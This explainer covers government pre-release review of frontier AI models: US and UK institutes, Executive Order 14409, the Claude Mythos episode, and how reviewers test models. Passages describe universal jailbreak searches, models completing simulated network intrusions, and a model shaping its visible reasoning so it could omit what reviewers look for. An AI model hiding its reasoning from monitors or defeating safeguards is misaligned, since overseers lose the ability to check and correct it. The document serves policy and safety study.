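# Government review of frontier AI models before release: timing, authority and leverage

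## What is government pre-release review?

In government pre-release review, a government, or a body acting for it, examines a frontier AI model before the developer makes the model generally available. A frontier model is a general-purpose system among the most capable of its time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Reviewers try to find out what the model can do, above all whether it could help someone break into computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. They report their findings to the developer and to other officials.

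The best-known reviewers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both began in late 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute, and both rely largely on developers agreeing to show them unreleased models. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Later in 2026 CAISI changed its name to CAISSI, with the extra "S" standing for "superintelligence", according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story carried by América TeVé.

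### How review differs from testing, auditing and enforcement

Developers test their own models throughout development and publish some of the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a new model. Outsiders can do little to check this work. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, noted that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, without a common standard of quality, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Government reviewers may run some of the same tests, but they have no product to sell, and they report what they learn to officials who would otherwise hear it from the company or not at all.

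A private audit also brings in outsiders, but they usually work under contract to the developer, and they often check whether a company has done what it claims. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House, called on Congress in May 2026 to mandate third-party audits of developers' safety claims. A month later OpenAI asked for independent audits and, separately, for compulsory pre-release testing by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who favours compulsory review, argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government, according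 to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because governments routinely grant them to private contractors. Testing by a cleared contractor would count as government review, since the firm would be working for the government.

Unlike pre-release review, enforcement after release responds to something that has already happened, such as a fraud or an intrusion. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, includes both approaches, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers may give the government access to certain models before release, and the Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

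Review also differs from licensing, under which a developer may not release a model until a public authority approves it. The British government said from the start that its institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The trade association techUK (2024) described the institute's evaluations as early warning signs that leave the release decision to the developer. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, but CAISI's AI testers have no comparable standards to enforce.

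### The stages of a model's life

"Release" can mean several events, and a review may come before or after any of them. A model usually passes through six stages, though developers overlap and repeat them.

In pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network large amounts of text, code and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that material well. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent that can carry out long tasks, by training it further on example answers, ratings of its output, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. During this process, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A later checkpoint can behave differently from an earlier one, so a reviewer's findings apply primarily to the checkpoint they reviewed.

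Developers add safeguards to produce the version that customers use. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, checking who holds an account, and monitoring use. Refusal training is also part of post-training, so the line between the two stages is loose. According to NIST, however, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure the underlying capability.

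Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model for real work. It produces finished work, often computer code, and the first evidence of how the model behaves outside a test. It often begins before any outsider has access, so a review held before public release can still come after the company has started using the model daily.

Limited release gives a chosen group access to the model, either as a step towards general release or in place of it. Outside users can then report on the model and, if it is good at finding software flaws, defenders have time to repair them. In a general release, the developer either runs the model on its own servers as a service open to any customer or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Under Order 14409, the government's window of up to 30 days comes before the developer shares a model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical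 infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The window therefore precedes limited release, which may come well before any public release.

### Why governments want to look before release

Some of the abilities that make a model useful also make it dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a programmer fix them or an intruder exploit them, and one that explains laboratory methods can help a student or someone trying to grow a pathogen. The British government's first priorities for its institute were cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation and the acquisition of weapons, along with the risk that people lose control of a system that can deceive its operators or copy itself. The American centre's core concerns are narrower, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons,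 according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

British ministers went further and claimed that "only governments" can evaluate matters of national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon is correct, the tester has to know the right answer, which may be a state secret. But the claim is too strong for the field as a whole. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to hand over the results of their own tests for help with biological weapons and for the discovery of software vulnerabilities, which implies that they were already running such tests. Governments can add classified knowledge and information about what hostile groups are trying to do.

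Officials also know less than the developers do. The UK government attributed "large insight gaps" between industry, government, academia and the public to technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns. Developers had no clear channel for telling a government what they had found. Competition law and worries about intellectual property also limited what they could tell one another, and the new institute offered to act as an intermediary. Ministers said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise", which a reviewer can do without changing any release.

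Review before release also matters because some releases cannot be undone. A developer can tighten the filters on a model it runs on its own servers, or switch the model off, but it cannot retrieve published weights that other people have downloaded. Those people can also remove the safeguards, a danger that President Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) noted along with the "substantial benefits to innovation" of open publication. The last good time to review an open-weight model is therefore before release. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but it still applies, because an attacker who has used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software keeps that knowledge after the developer cuts off access.

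Pre-release review also has drawbacks, including delay and intrusion. In May 2026 Mr Trump postponed signing a first version of his order, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. When he did sign, the White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, since that would chill free speech and innovation. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reports both remarks. The Congressional Research Service raises the concern that a government creates a target for thieves when it gathers sensitive details about many models in its own systems.

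### From Bletchley to Claude Mythos

Government testing of frontier models became international on 2 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Representatives of ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models, both before and after deployment. In a press release, the UK government described this as a move away from relying solely on the companies to judge safety. The commitment was loose, since each government would act within its own legal framework and invest "depending on their circumstances". China had joined the summit's general declaration on AI risk but did not join the testing statement.

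Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a technical team. The institute announced in its third progress report that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment.

The United States had just taken a more coercive approach. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting duties on developers within 90 days, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial production for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, who held a model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations,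 or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not require companies to submit the model itself or to wait for an answer.

Even so, critics thought Mr Biden had exceeded his powers. A brief for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible crises of supply and production, and that the act gave them no general power to regulate AI. Mr Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

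Testing by agreement outlived the binding rules, which lasted less than fifteen months. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after the Biden order, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. These set out a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release and to suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). They left out the other frontier developers and, according to the Congressional Research Service, made no provision for public transparency about the tests. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and spoke of leaving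 behind regulation "used under the guise of national security". Its main work continued much as before, though it still has no basis in statute.

Attitudes in Washington changed in the spring of 2026. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that on 7 April Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to a small group of companies that included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model from the public, briefed the government and worked with its partners to patch the flaws. The editorial in Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised this approach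 as public-spirited.

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House, where the administration was seeking wider access to the model for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Early in May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Order 14409 followed on 2 June. CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) dates the end of the administration's hands-off approach to the unveiling of Mythos. The sequence of events supports this, although the administration wanted both to be protected from such a model and to use it, which are different motives.

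### Authority and leverage

A reviewer's authority is its legal power to obtain access or information, to set conditions, or to delay, forbid or reverse a release. Its leverage is its practical ability to change a developer's decision, with or without legal power. The Biden order gave officials limited authority. Under its reporting rules, they could demand information about a model but could not delay or forbid its release.

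In late April 2026, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan because of concerns about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. This was not an order, and Anthropic could in principle have ignored it, but the government had leverage over the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a quarrel over military use of its models, the company was fighting the government in court, and the two sides had only recently begun to mend relations, as The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) noted. Anthropic had nonetheless added another 150 organisations by 2 June, though the objection may have delayed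 or shaped the expansion.

Leverage can resemble authority when a company believes it cannot safely refuse. Order 14409 expressly rules out mandatory licensing, yet lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a licensing system in practice, under a framework the administration had not made public.

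## What does the United States ask of developers?

No federal law requires developers to show the US government a model before releasing it. The government relies on two voluntary arrangements. CAISI has signed testing agreements with individual developers since 2024, and Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 called for a separate process for models especially capable of attacking or defending computer systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence by intercepting communications and breaking into networks, has the leading technical role in that process. The order is public, but by mid-October the White House had not published the framework that puts it into effect.

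### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Most of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns the government's own computers. It directs agencies to strengthen their defences, hire specialists and set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Section 3 covers the review of models. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but did not need its agreement. The Treasury is an odd choice for this work, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, wondered why it would run the clearinghouse.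 They suggested that Scott Bessent's influence over AI policy since Mythos might explain it.

Paragraph (a) requires officials to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models through a classified benchmarking process, and to set the threshold past which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon. The wording is imprecise, because the only determination in the text's preceding sentence is where to set the threshold. The NSA director presumably also decides whether a particular model has passed it, but paragraph (b) leaves that decision to "the Federal Government".

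President Biden's order instead based its threshold on the number of computing operations used in training. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that developers can stay just under the line, that better algorithms get more from the same computing, and that post-training can add abilities with little extra computing. A capability test avoids these faults, but nobody can run it until the model exists in some form. Because the capability threshold is secret, researchers cannot work out beforehand whether the current order will cover the model they are training. De Mooy contrasts this with encryption export rules, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered control and classified only its assessment methods.

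The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI might still test it. It is also unclear how large an advance has to be to qualify. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said after the signing that the order was for marked jumps in cyber ability, such as Mythos, not incremental updates to existing models, but the text contains no such limit.

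Under the voluntary framework in paragraph (b) of the White House text, developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, they could give the government access for "up to 30 days", ending on the date they plan to share the model with "other trusted partners". They could also work with the government to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days of government access back from the date a developer releases a covered model to trusted partners. Many news reports, including The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, instead count back from public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's access could begin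 on 2 August, 60 days before public release. The gap could be longer, because the order sets no length for the stage in which only trusted partners have the model. The order also has no provision for a developer that wants to skip that stage and release a covered model to everyone at once.

The phrase "up to" makes thirty days a maximum, so a developer that offered access for three days would still be within the text. The window ends on a date that the developer has planned, and Section 3 gives the government no power to move that date. Companies may still have to treat the full period as a fixed part of their schedules. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their release timelines should allow for it.

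The order does not define "access". It could mean an ordinary account, a version with reduced safeguards or a copy of the weights, and these would let officials learn very different amounts. Any access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer worried about leaks would need a separate contract. According to the Congressional Research Service, participants may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team test results.

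The joint choice of trusted partners may have the largest commercial effect. Its stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help, including access to covered models where appropriate. An organisation with early access can look for flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the scheme overall, accepted that it would hand officials "a lever to pick winners and losers". By early August roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

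The order sets no consequence for an adverse finding. If officials conclude that a model is dangerous, Section 3 does not require the developer to fix it, delay its release or tell the public, nor does it require officials to recommend anything. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and a designation leads only to the access and the choice of partners described in paragraph (b).

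Paragraph (c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An executive order could not have created such a requirement on its own. As Just Security noted, the administration would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one. Paragraph (c) also applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves departments' authority under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Critics, including the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), regard the scheme as voluntary in name only, in large part because of that episode.

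### The draft that Mr Trump refused to sign

Mr Trump had nearly signed an earlier version. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours before, when some executives were already flying to Washington. The cancellation reportedly followed a conversation in which Mr Sacks told the president that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down to China's benefit, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that he telephoned that morning. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, reports that they spoke the previous evening, and also that the ceremony may have been cancelled because the best-known chief executives could not attend.

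News reports also disagreed about what the draft contained. Some gave its review window as 14 to 90 days, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that developers would submit models "at least 90 days" before release. Reports earlier in May said the White House was considering compulsory vetting. The best evidence is the draft itself, which Gizmodo obtained from a source with knowledge of the negotiations and printed in full. The draft set a window of "up to 90 days" before release to other trusted partners, with no minimum.

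Participation was voluntary under the draft too. Its disclaimer of licensing was identical to the one in the order that Mr Trump signed twelve days later. The leaked copy has no exact date, so its wording may differ from that of the version SiliconANGLE described, which the White House had reportedly shared with companies on 19 May. SiliconANGLE reported that this version also let developers choose whether to participate.

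Section 3 changed little between the draft and the final order. The maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the list of officials to consult, where the draft had named only the director of NIST. The final order kept the classified benchmark, the NSA director's role and the joint selection of partners. The shorter access period was the only substantial change in this section that addressed Mr Trump's complaint about the lead over China. Fortune (2026) reported that he signed the final version without a ceremony.

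Frazier and Rozenshtein thought a formal scheme was better than none, because without the order officials would still have sought access to models, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They also expected that a government without a settled process would overreact to the first serious AI-enabled cyberattack. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, preferred to rely on CAISI's existing tests and warned that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool for later administrations. But the institute also favoured giving the government a few weeks with models that had materially new capabilities, so the two positions differ mainly over whether writing the process down would restrain officials or encourage them.

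### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

By the time the order appeared, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcements of 2024 and May 2026 did not name Meta or Nvidia, which publish the weights of some of their models. The agreements cover more kinds of danger than the order does, and they do not depend on a secret threshold.

CAISI also draws on specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with members from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI is a small civilian office that could not easily hire its own experts on nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens, and much of the information those experts use is classified.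 The NSA belonged to the taskforce from the start, so it could take part in model testing well before the order gave it a larger role.

NIST's own count is more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026. That total includes models already on the market, so it overstates the number of pre-release reviews by an unknown amount. It also does not show how often developers changed anything as a result. Outsiders may find such questions harder to answer because, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI within days of the order to stop publishing its model assessments.

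The order does not mention CAISI, TRAINS or the existing agreements. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that the draft would have extended CAISI's work, largely by adding a way to coordinate it. But the draft formally gave the decisive cyber judgement to an intelligence agency, the NSA, which some critics dislike because the NSA also has uses for software flaws. A developer with a CAISI agreement could therefore face two sets of cyber tests, or one joint set.

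### The unpublished framework

The agencies appear to have met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and that the White House was also withholding the framework, which was unclassified. The order required secrecy only for the benchmarking process, so the administration chose to withhold the rest.

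Reports conflict over which companies had seen the text by then. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The next day, Semafor cited people familiar with the plans as saying that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen details. Both accounts could be right if the companies had reviewed an early draft but not the final version. The order required agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", which makes some earlier consultation likely.

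On 4 August representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to go through the framework with the National Cyber Director's office. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were frustrated by what they considered inconsistent reviews and hoped the framework would resolve the problem. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was leading the work jointly with Mr Bessent and Mr Lutnick.

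The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, at least for now. Two people at the meeting told Yicai that officials had ruled out testing such models in this round, and The Standard, citing Axios, reported that the process would apply only to closed models, which stay under the developer's control. The exemption, which the order does not require, removes from review the models that a developer cannot recall after release.

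One reason to exempt open models from review is that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers of such models, would be unlikely to submit their work to the NSA. Reviewing only American open models could therefore put them at a disadvantage to their closest rivals. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also argue that open models help defenders and prevent a few closed companies from dominating the market. But Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

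Because the framework is secret, companies that were not at the meeting have to decide whether to join without having read its terms. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews, and that the coalition thought secrecy would entrench the biggest companies. Five Democratic senators had already asked the administration to explain how it evaluates models.

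Despite these appeals, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open. The milestones that the White House announced on 3 December belong to a separate accord with six companies. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. These checks inside the companies do not show how the government reviews a model.

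### A model's path through the process

The table below follows a closed model with strong cyber capabilities through the order's process. The right-hand column lists what the public does not know, though companies that attended the August meeting may know some of it. Several of these gaps come from De Mooy's list of questions. She notes that the restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June and July showed that no public rule sets when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out.

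| Step | What the order provides | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. | Which office takes the request, and which checkpoint the developer should submit |
| Benchmark | Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities through a classified process. | The tests, who runs them, how long they take, and whether CAISI's results count |
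| Designation | The NSA director determines the threshold and presumably applies it to the model. | The threshold, the standard of evidence, and any deadline for a decision |
| Government access | The developer may give access for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. | The form of access, the start of the clock, the grounds for an extension, and whether the developer may share the model with a foreign government |
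| Findings | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". | The possible outcomes, and whether officials must explain them |
| Choice of partners | The developer and the government select trusted partners together. | The criteria, and who prevails in a disagreement |
| Limited release | Trusted partners use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. | How long this stage lasts, and whether officials can prolong it |
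| General release | The developer needs no licence under the order. | Whether officials expect to give their agreement first |
| Appeal and publicity | The order provides for neither. | Whether the framework allows a developer to contest a finding, and whether officials will publish even the number of models reviewed |

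## What do reviewers test, and how?

Reviewers measure what a model can do at its best, how much effort it takes to get round its safeguards and, increasingly, how it behaves when it works alone for hours. Most of the public detail comes from Britain, partly because CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its assessments. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology.

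The British and American institutes have sometimes tested models together. They agreed to do so in April 2024, and late that year they published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to the index of UK AISI's blog. In July 2026 UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The two institutes found it weaker at hacking than the leading closed American models.

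### From agreement to report

The developer and the reviewers first agree on which risks to test, on which version of the model and with what access. The developer then hands over a checkpoint, which may not be the one it releases. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, received a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Outsiders have little means of checking whether such a version is representative.

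Reviewers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. If they make little effort, they will underestimate it, because a model that fails a task at first may succeed with better tools, clearer instructions or more time. An important setting is the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes as it works. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes self-contained hacking tasks, each capped at 2.5 million tokens. The institute keeps the cap low so that it can compare models over time. Without it, the newest models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a meaningful score. For attacks on whole simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens.

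Reviewers need a version of the model with its protections switched on to test safeguards. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, and record how long the search takes. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, although every system that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested remained vulnerable in some way. The time also depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that takes a human expert several hours to break may take a well-equipped attacker much less time.

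Reviewers then compare the results with those of earlier models and of people. UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short hacking tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the institute could not measure how far the model's ability exceeded the test.

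In biology, reviewers can test how well human volunteers perform a task with a model's help and with the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus with help from AI models than with the internet alone. This design measures how much a model adds to what people can already do. Testing the model's own knowledge cannot show that, since a novice may fail to ask the right questions or to follow a correct answer.

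After testing, the reviewers report to the developer and to other officials, and decide what to publish. They may hold back details that would help an attacker. The developer may publish first. OpenAI included a summary of UK AISI's findings on Astra in its system card on 3 September, and readers had only that summary until the institute published its own account on 28 September.

### Forms of access

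The access reviewers agree to at the start limits what they can find out. The table lists the main forms of access, and a single review can combine several.

| Form of access | Question a reviewer can answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface, safeguards on | What can a customer get from the model, and how hard are the safeguards to get round? | Whether a refusal hides a real ability |
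| Reduced-safeguard version | What could the model do for someone who had defeated its safeguards? | How difficult it would be to defeat them |
| Visible reasoning | Did the model notice the test, or recognise a rule before breaking it? | Any reasoning that the model did not write out |
| Fine-tuning (further training by the reviewer) | Can more training remove the safeguards, or bring out abilities that prompting did not? | Whether likely attackers have the data and skill to do the same |
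| Internal documents | How does the developer protect, monitor and use the model? | Whether staff follow the documents |
| Classified facilities | Is the model's advice correct and useful when experts check it against secret knowledge? | Whether independent experts would agree |

The difference between the first two forms of access can be large. In one of OpenAI's tests on troubleshooting biology experiments, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after adjustment for questions it refused. A reviewer with only the ordinary interface might mistake some of those refusals for a lack of knowledge.

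Visible reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is the working that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Apollo had access to it for Astra but not for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for one of its comparisons. This access may also be becoming less useful. When OpenAI told Astra to word its reasoning in a particular way, for example without certain keywords, the model complied in 60.9% of medium-length passages, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control could in principle leave out what a reviewer is looking for. UK AISI's tests also suggested that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

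Fine-tuning is especially relevant to open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but fine-tuning might undo its effect.

Access inside the company matters for assessing risks that begin before release. OpenAI's leadership relied partly on an internal safeguards report when it decided to release Astra. The public version leaves out details that could help attackers, so a reviewer without the full report has to infer the strength of some safeguards from outside. UK AISI has gone further with some developers and run test attacks on the systems they use to monitor their own models.

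### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026 used two kinds of cyber test. In the simpler kind, capture-the-flag, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute later put GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The gap was within the margin of error and smaller than the drop in Mythos Preview's score between the two reports.

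These challenges test skills one at a time, while a real intrusion combines many of them. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute had moved to custom-built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic and included little of the monitoring a defender would do.

The main range in the Mythos evaluation, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out the attack on its own. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million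 tokens, so the institute expected better results with a higher limit.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the failure showed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but the first completion of Cooling Tower suggests that the model had improved. An official relying on the April report would have underestimated the newer checkpoint, which had the same model name.

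UK AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. A real attacker would also have needed a way into the target network, access to a model that Anthropic had restricted, and a way around the model's safeguards.

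A completion rate of three in ten is less of a problem for an attacker than for an ordinary customer. An attacker who can run many attempts needs only one to succeed, provided that the failures do not alert the victim. The 20-hour estimate measures how much skilled labour the model might replace, not how much damage it would do.

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it does not show that the test results were wrong. Safeguards may have stopped some attackers, and others may not yet have learned to use the models well.

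UK AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. It added stronger access controls and automated protection on individual machines, and did not plant a route to the target. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in tokens. The institute tested that model just before its release and had not expected any public model to complete the range in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

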